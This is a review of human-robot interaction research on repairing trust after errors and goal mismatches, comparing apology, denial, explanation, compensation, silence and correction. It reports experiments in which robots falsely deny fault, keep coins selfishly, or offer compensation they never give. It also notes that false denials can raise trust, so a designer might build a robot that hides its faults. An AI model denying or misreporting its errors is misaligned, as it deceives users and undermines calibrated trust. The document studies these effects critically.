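# Repair after errors and goal mismatches in human-robot and human-AI work: apology, explanation, compensation, denial and correction

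## What goes wrong in joint work, and the ways a system can respond

Robots and AI systems that work with people make mistakes, and sometimes they pursue something their human partner did not want. Repair is what the system says or does next to restore the joint work, the partner's trust, or both. Most research on repair comes from the field of human-robot interaction, which takes much of its vocabulary from psychologists who study how people regain each other's trust. One such term is "trust violation", an event that lowers a person's trust because their partner fell short of expectations.

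A warehouse gives a simple case. Esterwood and Robert, in *Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021), had people work on screen with a simulated robot that picked up ten boxes and presented them one at a time. The person checked the number on each box and approved or rejected it. Approved boxes went onto a conveyor belt and rejected ones back to a pile. Three of the ten boxes were wrong, and after each wrong one the robot gave an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, always the same kind for the same participant. Other researchers have added compensation, silence and correction, which in a warehouse might look like this:

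- Apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- Denial: "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong."
- Explanation: "I see, that was the wrong serial number."
- Promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box."
- Compensation: the robot offers to load some extra boxes to make up for the delay.
- Silence: the robot says nothing and reaches for the next box.
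- Correction, the one response that is an action: the robot puts the wrong box back and fetches the right one.

*A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) adopts a definition of apology as an expression of remorse that admits fault, openly or by implication. A denial rejects the blame and usually points to an outside cause. Denials can be true, but the one in the warehouse was false, as the person could see from the number on the box. An explanation gives the reason for the failure, with or without regret. The warehouse sentence barely qualifies, since it names what was wrong with the box but not why the robot picked it. In a better example from the review, a robot reports that it missed an object because its sensors were not calibrated. A promise states an intention to act well in the future.

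Compensation is something of value, offered or given, to make up for the loss. Nagy's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (2023), adds that it typically matches the loss in value but can also be symbolic. Offering differs from giving because a robot may not deliver what it offers. In one version of Nagy's coin-collecting game, the robot announced that it would find extra coins for the team, then found none for the rest of the game. Many experiments use silence as the comparison condition, to test whether a message does better than no message. Correction fixes the failed part of the task, whatever the robot says. Researchers have studied it much less than verbal responses, and *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), in reviewing earlier work, describes physical repair as a recent turn in a mostly verbal literature.

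Actual messages often combine several kinds of repair. In the laboratory game in *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), one "apology" combined an apology, an explanation and a promise in four short sentences: the robot said that it was sorry, that it had pushed the wrong button, that it was at fault and that it would not happen again. Nagy took more care to keep the categories apart, asking 20 people to rate how strongly each of 26 candidate messages came across as an apology, a denial, an explanation or a compensation. Two studies of "apology" may therefore have tested different things, and the exact words are worth checking before comparing their results.

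### Mismatches and failures

The wrong box is an example of misalignment between a system and its user. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, describes three forms of misalignment.

Goals or methods can conflict. In the experiment *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a partner leads the participant through a mission and warns of danger. In one version, the partner puts the mission first and takes the fastest route despite the risk. The participant may also want the mission to succeed, but without taking that risk.

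A system can misunderstand an instruction and correctly carry out what it understood. For example, a worker asks for "the next box", meaning the next one on the order sheet, and the robot brings the next one on the pile.

A robot can be less capable than its human partner expects. For example, a worker assumes that a robot can tell serial numbers apart, but it brings the wrong box three times out of ten.

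In a goal mismatch, the system has different goals or priorities from its partner, or interprets an instruction differently. Better sensors may fix a lack of ability, but they do little for a robot that is competently carrying out the wrong plan. Someone first has to notice that the system is pursuing the wrong goal, and the correction then has to change that goal.

Engineers tend to sort failures by cause. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, trace a chain from fault to error to failure. For example, poor lighting (the fault) leads to an error in face recognition, which leads to a failure, meaning behaviour that departs from the ideal, normal or correct. They also count perceived failures, since people sometimes mistake intended but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction. They mainly divide failures into technical failures, in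 hardware or software, and interaction failures, which arise from uncertainty in dealing with the surroundings, other agents and people. They rate a failure's severity separately for the robot's functioning and for its future acceptance, because a rude remark, for instance, may put a user off a robot that still works properly. Nearly all of the 52 studies they reviewed dealt with technical failures, a few with breaches of social norms and none with human error. The early evidence therefore covers robots that break down far more than robots that function properly but do something unwanted.

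In *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) match failures to responses. They ask whether the system did what its makers intended and whether, in hindsight, it should behave that way.

| Type of failure | What happened | Proposed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The system did what its makers intended, but they intended the wrong thing | Redesign the interaction, explain, apologise |
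| System | The system did not do what its makers intended | Fix the problem, explain, apologise, propose an alternative |
| Expectation | The system behaved as it should, but the user expected something else | Explain, apologise, redesign the interaction; also train the user if the robot left out an expected action or took an unexpected one |
| User | The person acted in a way they were not supposed to | Train the user or redesign the interaction; if the act was deliberate, ask for a justification, show emotion or call in an authority |

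The pairings are proposals that Tolmeijer and colleagues drew from literature and experience, and did not test in the taxonomy paper. To show how a designer might use them, the team scored the failures of a mobile robot that spent a total of just over a year in a care home, multiplying the likelihood of each type by its impact on trust. Software failures had the highest risk score. The robot had to ask for help with navigation about every two hours, or roughly once in seven interactions. Unexpected actions scored almost as high because, although rarer, they damaged trust more. One participant called the robot "stupid" for talking to a wall. Mistaking a wall for a person looks more like a system failure than an expectation failure, which suggests that the boundaries between types are hard to apply even for the people who drew them. The team acknowledges that several of the scores were informed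 guesses.

### Competence, integrity and two kinds of trust

Most repair experiments focus less on the cause of a failure than on how the person interprets it. In a competence failure, the system tried to do its part but could not, whereas in an integrity failure it could have done its part but chose not to, or it broke its word. Sebo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two accountants who file the same incorrect tax return for a client, one because of not knowing the relevant tax code and the other on purpose.

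Experimenters can hold the loss constant and vary the robot's apparent motive, which lets them attribute any difference in trust to that motive. In Sebo and colleagues' game, a small humanoid robot promised not to immobilise the participant's spaceship and then immobilised it. The robot exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which made the act seem like an accident, or "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made it seem like a betrayal. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a search game in which the team loses 100 points whether the robot picks up a red circle or a pink triangle, but only the triangle adds 100 points to the robot's own score. In Nagy's game, the team scores zero for the round either because the robot found no coins or because it kept its coins for itself.

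Labels vary between papers. The published article on Nagy's experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), uses the terms "performance" and "moral" violations, while the thesis uses "competence" and "integrity". Esterwood and Robert also list a separate category, violations of benevolence, which imply ill will, such as a robot undermining one teammate to help another. They found no robot study that had explicitly examined this category. A goal mismatch is not always an integrity failure, since a robot that misread an instruction has not broken a promise.

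Two kinds of trust correspond to the two kinds of failure. Performance trust is the expectation that a system is able and reliable, and moral trust is the expectation that it is honest, fair and well-meaning. A system can earn one without the other. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) give the examples of an AI that is highly capable but deceptive and one that is ethically aligned but unreliable.

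Some philosophers argue that moral trust in a machine makes no sense. They say trust between people depends on good will and responsiveness to obligations, and a machine has neither, so people can only rely on it as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues leave open whether this is right about machines, but reply that people's attitudes are a separate matter. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That reply seems sufficient for research on repair, because a person who feels cheated by a robot may stop working with it whether or not the robot can cheat.

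Several of the experiments measure both kinds of trust with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they built it in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. For the current version, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into groups of their own choosing, and the terms fell into five clusters. The questionnaire has four items for each cluster, 20 in all. The reliable and competent subscales measure performance trust, and the ethical, transparent and benevolent subscales measure moral trust. Respondents rate how far each term applies to the robot, or choose "Does Not Fit" if a term seems absurd for that robot.

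The items within each subscale are consistent with one another, but the subscales also correlate, often above 0.5, and analyses of actual ratings typically find only two underlying factors. The split between performance and moral trust is therefore better supported than the finer division into five. Malle and Ullman also report that people choose "Does Not Fit" more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items, so a moral-trust average for a robot arm may come only from the people who thought the question made sense. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) questions whether a scale that works on written descriptions will work reliably in a real interaction. Participants in the validation read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, rated it, received new information and rated it again.

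### Four outcomes that can come apart

After a repair attempt, researchers can record the task result, reliance and willingness to work together again, as well as reported trust. The task result is the simplest measure, such as points, completion time or the number of correct boxes on the belt. Reliance is whether people hand the system a task, follow it or share with it. In the study by Khavas and colleagues, participants decide at the end of each round whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, before seeing what the robot found. Nagy's participants choose between putting their own points into the team score and keeping them, also before seeing the robot's result. Reported trust comes from questionnaires such as the MDMT, or from quick ratings after each round. Willingness to work together again can be measured with a single question at the end, as in Nagy's study. *Would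 You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study, examines willingness to re-engage, and Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to ask about intention to reuse the robot.

These outcomes need not change together. The task result depends on both partners, so a warehouse worker who does not trust the robot at all but checks every number will still send ten boxes down the line without an error. Reliance also depends on the reward for it. Nagy's game offered a bonus of $1.40 for a high team score and $0.40 for a high individual one, so a suspicious player might still have gambled on the team. Some players also kept their points because they had found no coins and did not want to give the team a zero, rather than out of suspicion. In Sebo and colleagues' game, the behavioural measure was whether participants used a power-up to immobilise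 the robot in return. Doing so earned them about 58 points on average, against 90 for the alternative, so the measure reflects a desire to retaliate more than a refusal to rely on the robot.

Outside games, people's reported trust in AI can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious or see the risk as high. They also describe people who say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet change their judgements by about the same amount in response to either.

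Researchers have studied how repair affects trust far more than how it affects performance. Of the 22 studies of physical robots that Esterwood and Robert reviewed, 19 measured trust or trust-related behaviour such as compliance, 7 measured acceptance of the robot, and only 2 measured performance. As of 2022, it was still largely an open question whether repair helps to get the work done.

### Calibrated trust

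A message that raises trust does not necessarily help the person. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Harland and colleagues use "undertrust" for trusting a system too little, which leads people to leave a useful system idle, and "overtrust" for trusting it too much, which leads them to rely on it where it will fail. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe an emergency experiment that shows overtrust, in which people tended to follow a guide robot even though half of them had watched the same robot navigate badly minutes before. Everett and colleagues point to overtrust in financial decisions and in distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians, and conclude that it matters more for an AI system to be trustworthy than for people to trust it.

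The warehouse study shows how repair can make people's trust a poorer match for a robot's reliability. Esterwood and Robert set the robot's reliability at 70 percent because earlier work had found that automation improves performance only above 67 percent. A robot that close to the threshold is barely worth using, and its work needs checking. It made the same mistakes with the same boxes whatever it said afterwards, so if "I'll do better next time" persuaded anyone to check less carefully, the promise made the joint work worse. An explanation that tells the person when the robot is likely to err could improve the joint work by lowering trust in just those cases. That benefit would not show up in an overall trust score, and could even look like a loss.

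### What each kind of study can show

Online experiments give every participant the same failure and can compare many messages at once, but the robot is a picture or an animation and little is at stake. The groups can also end up small: two of the ten conditions in Nagy's experiment kept only 14 people after exclusions. The warehouse experiment had no silent condition, so it can rank four messages but cannot show that any of them beats saying nothing. Laboratory experiments put a physical robot in front of the person, as Sebo and colleagues did with 82 participants, and can record behaviour that a screen does not prompt. But laboratory sessions are short, usually involve a game, and are costly enough to keep samples modest. Khavas and colleagues planned to use both settings, with 100 people online to compare the two violations and 60 in the laboratory to see whether brain signals could tell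 them apart. Pooled studies combine many experiments to estimate an average effect, which helps when single results conflict. However, the average can show whether a repair message beats silence only where the original experiments included silence, and it can mix mild failures with severe ones, or bare apologies with apologies that also explain and promise.

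## Why each response should work: theory and findings about people

Most theories of why the responses in the warehouse should work come from research on people. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) pairs four of the responses with mechanisms: apology with forgiving, explanation with informing, denial with misinforming, and promise with forgetting.

### The mechanisms

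Someone who forgives a failure still knows it happened but no longer holds it against the other party. *Self-Protection Predicts Lower Willingness to Apologize* (2021) describes apology as one of the strongest predictors of forgiveness between people. But *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*, from the Association for Psychological Science, cites research by De Cremer and colleagues showing that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to. Experiments that ask people to imagine a robot's apology may therefore overstate its effect.

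An apology can win forgiveness, but Harland and colleagues describe how it can also comfort the victim, show that the offender accepts the standard it broke, and give information about what went wrong and what will change. That information is useful even to someone who thinks a robot has no feelings.

An explanation works only by giving information, so its effect on trust depends on what it reveals. Revealing a selfish motive, for example, would probably lower trust.

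Denial works if the person comes to blame something other than the system. Esterwood calls denial "misinforming" because denials rely largely on inaccurate information, but a true denial corrects a mistaken belief about who was at fault. Either way, a denial gives the person no reason to expect the system to behave better, because it implies that the system has nothing to fix.

A promise turns attention from past to future behaviour. It raises expectations without offering evidence, so performance on the next few boxes can confirm or discredit it.

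Compensation is meant to restore fairness. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that when a transgressor compensates voluntarily, the victim sees the cause of the violation as less likely to recur, therefore sees the transgressor as fairer, and so trusts them again. A robot's compensation might fail at the first step if the person thinks the robot was programmed to compensate and so didn't do it voluntarily.

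Explaining why correction should work takes less theory, because correction restores the task and shows that the system can do the job. If the system stays silent, the person is left to judge it by the failure.

### Why one dishonest act counts for more than one mistake

Apologising hurts offenders by confirming their guilt, but helps them by showing regret, which suggests that they will try to do better. Denial may remove the guilt but gives no sign of improvement. By the early 2000s, experiments had produced mixed results. In games where players could exploit each other, apology restored cooperation better than denial, at least in short interactions. But viewers of a staged political debate gave more votes to a candidate who denied sexual or financial misconduct than to one who apologised for it.

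Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, suggested that both results could be right, because people draw different conclusions from failures of competence and of integrity. Their argument builds on a model that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979:

1. Able people sometimes perform badly, for example when they are not trying, but people without the ability cannot perform well. One failure therefore says little about ability, while one success says a lot.
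2. People expect someone honest never to cheat, but they know that dishonest people behave honestly when someone is watching or when honesty pays. One dishonest act therefore says a lot about integrity, while one honest act says little.
3. After a competence failure, admitting guilt costs little, and people are willing to believe that the offender will succeed next time. Apology should work better than denial.
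4. After an integrity failure, admitting guilt costs a lot, and later good behaviour proves little. Denial should work better than apology.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a manager is 90 percent sure that an accountant is competent and 90 percent sure that the accountant is honest. If the manager believes that incompetent accountants file wrong returns three times as often as competent ones, one wrong return lowers the manager's confidence in the accountant's competence to 75 percent. If the manager believes that dishonest accountants falsify returns a hundred times as often as honest ones, one falsified return lowers the manager's confidence in the accountant's honesty to about 8 percent.

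The case for denial depends on doubt about who caused the error. Participants in many robot experiments have little doubt, because they watch the robot fail.

### Apology and denial in a job interview

Kim and colleagues tested the argument on 200 students in business courses. Each student played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview with an applicant. In it, the recruiter mentioned an accusation from the applicant's previous workplace that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income, either through ignorance of the rules or on purpose. The accusation is much like Sebo and colleagues' example of the two accountants.

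The applicant then either apologised or denied the accusation. In the apology, she took responsibility, said sorry and said it would not happen again. In the denial, she blamed office politics and said the new firm would not have to worry about such a thing. Both replies therefore included some reassurance about the future.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read, after the interview, that the state accountancy board had found the applicant either guilty or innocent. The table gives their average ratings of her integrity, then of their likelihood of hiring her, both on seven-point scales.

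| Accusation and reply | Guilt unknown | Found guilty | Found innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, apology | 5.32 / 4.56 | 4.60 / 4.21 | 5.34 / 5.20 |
| Competence, denial | 4.27 / 4.22 | 2.62 / 2.85 | 5.07 / 5.31 |
| Integrity, apology | 2.73 / 3.57 | 2.63 / 4.07 | 3.39 / 4.38 |
| Integrity, denial | 4.39 / 4.45 | 2.72 / 2.82 | 5.30 / 5.67 |

When guilt was unknown, apology did better after the competence accusation and denial did better after the integrity accusation, as predicted. The difference was clearest in ratings of the applicant's integrity. But her reply hardly affected ratings of her competence, which after the competence accusation averaged 4.56 with an apology and 4.46 with a denial. Apologising for a mistake made her seem more honest rather than more able, which is not quite the mechanism in the theory.

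The "found guilty" column is the closest match to a robot whose failure people can see. In that column, apology worked far better than denial after a competence failure. After an integrity failure, denial no longer had a clear advantage. The integrity ratings were almost equal, and students were more willing to hire the applicant who had apologised. For both kinds of accusation, trust fell when the ruling contradicted the applicant's reply, even when she had apologised for something she had not done.

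Neither reply restored trust completely. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation. The integrity accusation lowered their average rating of her integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. In the main experiment, the average rating after a denial was 4.39. Kim and colleagues' main experiments compared apology with denial but did not test an applicant who said nothing.

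They also worried that people reward lying. An applicant who falsely denied an integrity failure did about as well as one who admitted it on most measures, though not on hiring. A designer who wanted only to raise trust might draw the wrong lesson and build a robot that denies its faults whenever nobody can check.

In a follow-up, *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006), 189 students saw a similar interview in which the accountant always apologised but either took all the blame or put some of it on outside causes. Taking all the blame worked better after a competence failure but worse after an integrity failure. People are least likely to believe an excuse after an integrity failure, so the fact that it helped there suggests that admitting to dishonesty is so damaging that even a doubtful excuse is better than none.

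Organisations may be different. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, an organisation responded to an ethical failure by apologising, making an excuse or refusing to accept responsibility. The apology gained trust because people found it more credible, although it had a drawback compared with the other two responses. So even among people, denial is not a reliable response to integrity failures.

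### The parts of an apology

Harland and colleagues collected twelve components of apology from research on people. People usually put nine of them into words and convey the other three (dialogue, engagement and demonstration) through their behaviour. Here is how each might look after the warehouse robot brings the wrong box:

| Component | What the robot might say or do | Response it overlaps with |
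|---|---|---|
| Cue | "Sorry." | |
| Responsibility | "That was my mistake." | |
| Affirmation | "You got the wrong box, and it cost us time." | |
| Explanation | "Glare hid part of the serial number." | Explanation |
| Moral admission | "It was careless not to check." | |
| Regret | "I wish it hadn't happened." | |
| Reform | "From now on I'll scan every number twice." | Promise |
| Repair | "Let me fetch the right one." | Offer of correction or compensation |
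| Petition | "Please forgive me." | |
| Dialogue | Lets the worker reply, and responds | |
| Engagement | Shows concern for the worker | |
| Demonstration | Fetches the right box and scans twice from then on | Correction |

Few apologies contain all twelve, and the boundaries between them are unclear. For example, Harland and colleagues could not find a precise account of what counts as regret. They treat compensation separately, as a measure of how much the offender gives up to restore the balance.

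Explanation, reform, repair and demonstration can all be parts of an apology, so an experiment that compares "apology" with "explanation" may be comparing a whole message with one of its parts. If the apology includes a reason, the experiment tests what remorse adds to an explanation; otherwise, it compares remorse with an explanation.

In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) tested six components of an apology, alone and in combination, and found that apologies with more components were more effective. The most important components were accepting responsibility, explaining the failure and offering to repair the damage. The last two overlap with responses that robot researchers often test as alternatives to apology. A long apology may also work better than a one-line denial because it has more components.

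The type of failure did not change how much each component of the apology mattered, according to *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), a news report on the same research. However, people were less willing to accept an apology for dishonesty than for incompetence. The participants only read the apologies, so the results don't cover tone of voice or facial expression, which a physical robot can imitate only in part.

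### Do people treat machines like people?

Researchers usually justify applying theory and findings about people to robots with a theory called "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to the theory, people automatically apply social rules to computers that give social cues, even when they don't believe the computer is human. *Talking body* describes early evidence for this: people rated a computer more highly when it was labelled a teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them.

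The founding experiment has failed to replicate. In 1994, a desktop computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. They gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with ten people in each group. People tend to be kinder when they assess someone face to face, and participants seemed to treat the computer the same way. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

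Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. Heyselaar also mentions the alternative possibility that today's participants assumed the two computers were connected, so they were polite to both.

Robots and chatbots give far more social cues than a desktop computer without a voice or face. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives this as one reason to expect that the theory still applies to chatbots. The evidence for robots is mixed. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020), 1,077 people played an online trust game, and describing their opponent as a robot or an AI made no difference to how much they trusted it.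 But *One size fits all?* reports that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. Findings about people are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about robots, but they cannot replace experiments with robots.

People also have reasons to take a machine's regret less seriously than a person's. The philosophers and *The Development of Overtrust* both argue that a machine has no sense of obligation. *Building trust in the age of human-machine interaction* argues that emotional ties help people forgive each other's lapses, whereas robots earn trust by performing consistently. Harland and colleagues add that an offender can validly admit responsibility only if it understands and controls its actions. A robot that plays a recorded "sorry" after every error does not meet that standard.

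Promises raise a similar problem. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) studied it with 162 people in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*. Each participant could take 5 euros or rely on a partner. If the partner cooperated, the partner earned 10 euros and the participant had a five-in-six chance of winning 12. If not, the partner earned 14 euros and the participant got nothing. The partner was a lifelike robot, a computer in a box or an actress, and either promised to cooperate or sent a message without a promise, such as "Good luck!"

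The promise had no significant effect for any of the three partners. It did seem to help among participants who saw their partner as human-like, raising the share who relied on the actress from 53 to 86 percent and on the robot from 85 to 100 percent, but it made no difference for the box. These groups had only 10 to 15 people each, and participants rated the partner's human-likeness after the game, so their decision to trust the partner may have affected the rating. The promise also came before any failure, and a promise from a robot that has just failed may be harder to believe.

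The asymmetry argument may work differently for machines. People excuse an able person's failure partly because anyone can have an off day. A robot does not get bored or stop trying, so one error may be stronger evidence of its ability than a person's error would be. And a person who thinks a robot has no motives may attribute a seemingly selfish act to a programming fault, and so see it as a failure of competence rather than integrity.

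### Predictions for robots

If people judge robots as they judge one another, a robot that makes a mistake should apologise and accept the blame. After an integrity failure, such as a broken promise, denial should work better than apology, but only while the person is unsure what happened. Nagy tested whether the effect of each response depended on the type of failure and did not find the predicted pattern.

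Explanations should help most when they name a cause that the person can watch for or someone can fix. After a goal mismatch, an explanation may reveal that the robot acted deliberately, and trust should then fall unless the robot also changes its goal. Compensation should work best when the robot took something for itself, because it then makes up for unfairness as well as loss.

How well promises and expressions of regret work should depend more on how people see the robot. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that some repairs may work better when people believe a robot can feel, and others when they believe it can form intentions. If people see the robot as only a machine, saying "sorry" should add little to an explanation of the error, and correcting the error, for example by fetching the right box, should restore more trust than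 either.

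## Online experiments that compare several responses

Few experiments compare compensation with silence. Nagy's online experiment, a coin-collecting game, compared silence with compensation, apology, denial and explanation after each of two kinds of failure. The 2023 thesis gives the detailed figures. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, the article that followed in October 2025, states its main conclusion in its title. The thesis results support choosing compensation over an apology, but not over silence.

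### Seven rounds in a maze

Players steered a blue square through a maze for 30 seconds at a time, collecting gold coins. Their partner was Pepper, a humanoid robot that they saw only as a picture and that supposedly searched another part of the maze. After each search, both partners decided where their coins should go, without knowing what the other would choose:

- If both shared, the game multiplied their scores and added the result to the team score.
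- If both kept their coins, each added them to an individual score.
- If only one shared, that partner got nothing, the other added their own coins to their individual score, and the team score stayed the same.

Sharing paid best as long as both partners did it and both had found something. A zero from either partner wiped out the round.

Pepper shared 2, 3 and 1 coins in the first three rounds, then failed four times in a row. In the competence version it went on sharing but found no coins. In the integrity version it found 4, 3, 5 and 4 coins and kept them all. The team gained nothing in these four rounds, whatever the player did. After each failure, Pepper either stayed silent or sent a message, always of the same type for the same player:

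| Response | Pepper found no coins | Pepper kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "My apologies for being a bad teammate. I am truly sorry."; a request for forgiveness; regret that it had not "searched better as promised" | The same first two; regret that it had not shared as promised |
| Denial | "I did contribute to the team score! Something else must have gone wrong."; "This wasn't my fault. The game must be broken."; a claim to have contributed and not to know what happened | The same |
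| Explanation | "I got lost and did not know where to go next"; too little time to look around; "my sensor was not working properly" | "I wanted to keep them for myself"; "it is common for players to add high points to their individual score"; a hope that the player would understand and that the team bonus was safe |
| Compensation | It would do better and "find extra coins for the team"; it would add some of its points to the team score | The same first offer; it would add some of its points to the player's individual score |

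Pepper never provided this compensation. In the competence version it had no points to add, and in the integrity version it still kept everything it found. There were only two compensation messages for four failures, so players must have read at least one of the offers again after Pepper had failed to honour it.

Nagy recruited 268 people in the United States through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and analysed data from 217 of them. People were most commonly excluded for wrongly answering a question about what Pepper had done with its score in the last two rounds. This check may have biased the results against denial, because a player who believed Pepper's claim to have shared, when it had kept its coins, would have answered wrongly and been excluded. The group that read those denials shrank by a third, from 21 people to 14, while the other nine groups lost between 4 and 15 percent.

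### Compensation against apology and silence

The next table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, weighting the two kinds of failure equally. The trust scores come from the MDMT questionnaire at the end of the game, and the honesty ratings come from rounds 5 to 7.

| Response | Performance trust | Moral trust | Honesty | Willingness to collaborate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 4.15 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.95 |
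| Silence | 3.96 | 3.48 | 3.99 | 3.31 |
| Denial | 3.77 | 3.10 | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| Explanation | 3.26 | 3.32 | 3.66 | 2.78 |
| Apology | 3.34 | 2.83 | 2.77 | 2.60 |

Compensation ranked first or second in every column, but few of the differences were statistically significant. Compensation scored significantly higher than apology and explanation on performance trust, and higher than apology on willingness to collaborate again. Compensation and silence both scored significantly higher than apology on honesty. Moral trust differed significantly across the five responses overall, but no two responses differed significantly from each other.

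Compensation did not score significantly better than silence on any measure. Nagy's discussion says that compensation received higher ratings than every other response, which is a stronger claim than these tests support. The article also says that compensation reduced discomfort. In the thesis, that result holds after a competence failure, where players rated their discomfort at 1.63 after compensation, nearly the same at 1.76 after silence, 2.65 after apology and 2.69 after denial.

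Willingness to collaborate again gives the clearest hint that compensation might be better than silence. When Pepper had found no coins, willingness averaged 5.05 with compensation and 4.00 with silence. When it had kept its coins, the averages were 2.84 and 2.62. In theory, compensation should work best after a partner has taken something for itself. Here its advantage over silence was larger when Pepper had found no coins, although Nagy found no reliable interaction between response and failure.

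Apology had the lowest average on three of the four measures. An apology may look insincere if the robot then does the same thing again. Among players whose robot kept its coins, the average honesty rating in round 4 was 3.00 with either apology or silence. By round 7, it had fallen to 1.23 with apology and 2.54 with silence. The thesis is inconsistent about whether players gave each rating before or after reading that round's message, but by round 7 they had read at least three apologies.

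Pepper's actions affected moral trust more than its response afterwards. Across the five responses, moral trust averaged 3.98 when Pepper had found nothing and 2.54 when it had kept its coins. That gap was about twice the gap between the best and worst responses.

Performance trust did not differ reliably between the two failures, perhaps because of how the questionnaire measures it. Nagy found that, in the two silent groups, players rated the selfish robot as more competent than the one that found nothing (5.05 against 3.90), but not as more reliable (3.26 against 3.61). Averaging these two subscales hides much of the difference in competence. One of the reliability items is "predictable", and players' comments show that by the last rounds they expected Pepper to fail, so a robot could gain points on this item by failing every time.

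The averages for moral trust weakly fit the pattern that Kim and colleagues' theory predicts. When Pepper had found nothing, moral trust was almost the same after an apology (3.76) as after a denial (3.75). When it had kept its coins, moral trust was higher after a denial (2.45) than after an apology (1.90). But the test for an interaction across both kinds of trust was not significant (p = .379), and with 14 to 28 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large interaction. The game also showed players what Pepper had found and what it had done with it, so they had little doubt about what had happened, and denial depends on such doubt.

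### Explanations that give players a reason to worry

Explanations after a competence failure produced the lowest performance trust of all ten groups, 3.05. This may have been a sensible reaction, because a robot that blames a faulty sensor and then finds nothing in the next round gives the player good reason to expect another zero. Pepper also gave a different reason each round, which could make each one less believable.

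The explanations after an integrity failure were mostly confessions. A player who read "I wanted to keep them for myself" learned that the failure was deliberate and that Pepper had a motive to repeat it. Honesty ratings in this group still averaged 3.19 over rounds 5 to 7, compared with 2.58 for silence and 1.51 for apology. Players may have rated Pepper as more honest because it admitted what it had done, though only 14 people read these messages. Their moral trust at the end was 2.80, no better than after silence. *Trust violations due to error or choice* likewise found that explaining a deliberate choice repaired perceptions of a partner's ability but not of its integrity or benevolence.

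A robot could explain a goal mismatch by reporting that it had misread an instruction, or that it had put speed ahead of safety on its operator's orders, rather than by confessing to greed. Nagy's result does not extend to explanations like these, which give people different grounds for judging whether the failure will happen again.

### Sharing with a robot that gives nothing back

The response made no detectable difference to whether players shared their coins (p = .934), but Nagy's test had little chance of finding one. It compared the percentage of each group that shared in each of the seven rounds. Players chose before they saw Pepper's choice, so the first repair message could not affect their decisions until round 5, and more than half of the percentages came from earlier rounds.

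In rounds 5 to 7, when Pepper had found nothing, average sharing ranged from 73 percent with explanation to 93 percent with denial. When it had kept its coins, sharing ranged from 51 percent with silence to 69 percent with explanation. Silence therefore had the lowest sharing after Pepper kept its coins, even though it had the best honesty rating overall. In round 7, 11 of the 28 players in that silent group still shared, compared with 40 of the 73 who had read a message. Groups this small could easily differ that much by chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the responses affects reliance.

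The type of failure did clearly affect whether players kept their coins. In the silent groups, about 4 percent kept them in round 4, before they had seen a failure. That share rose to 61 percent by round 7 if Pepper had been selfish, but only to 22 percent if it had found nothing.

A good response probably should not have kept people sharing, because Pepper contributed nothing from round 4 onwards and every coin a player shared was lost. Players with calibrated trust would have stopped sharing after a failure or two. Compensation probably should not have led to high trust ratings either, since the robot that offered it performed no better than the others and did not keep its word.

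Nagy suggests that compensation suits a game in which each failure loses the player points and reduces the chance of a bonus. Even an unpaid offer of points may help, because it at least concerns what the player lost. But compensation was also the only response in which Pepper talked about doing better in future, and "I will perform better in the next round" is almost the promise that the warehouse robot makes. Nagy did not test promises separately, so some of the apparent benefit of compensation may come from the promise. An experiment that paid the points to some players and only offered them to others would help to settle this. *Would You Trust Me Now?* tests compensation in the laboratory, alongside apology and denial.

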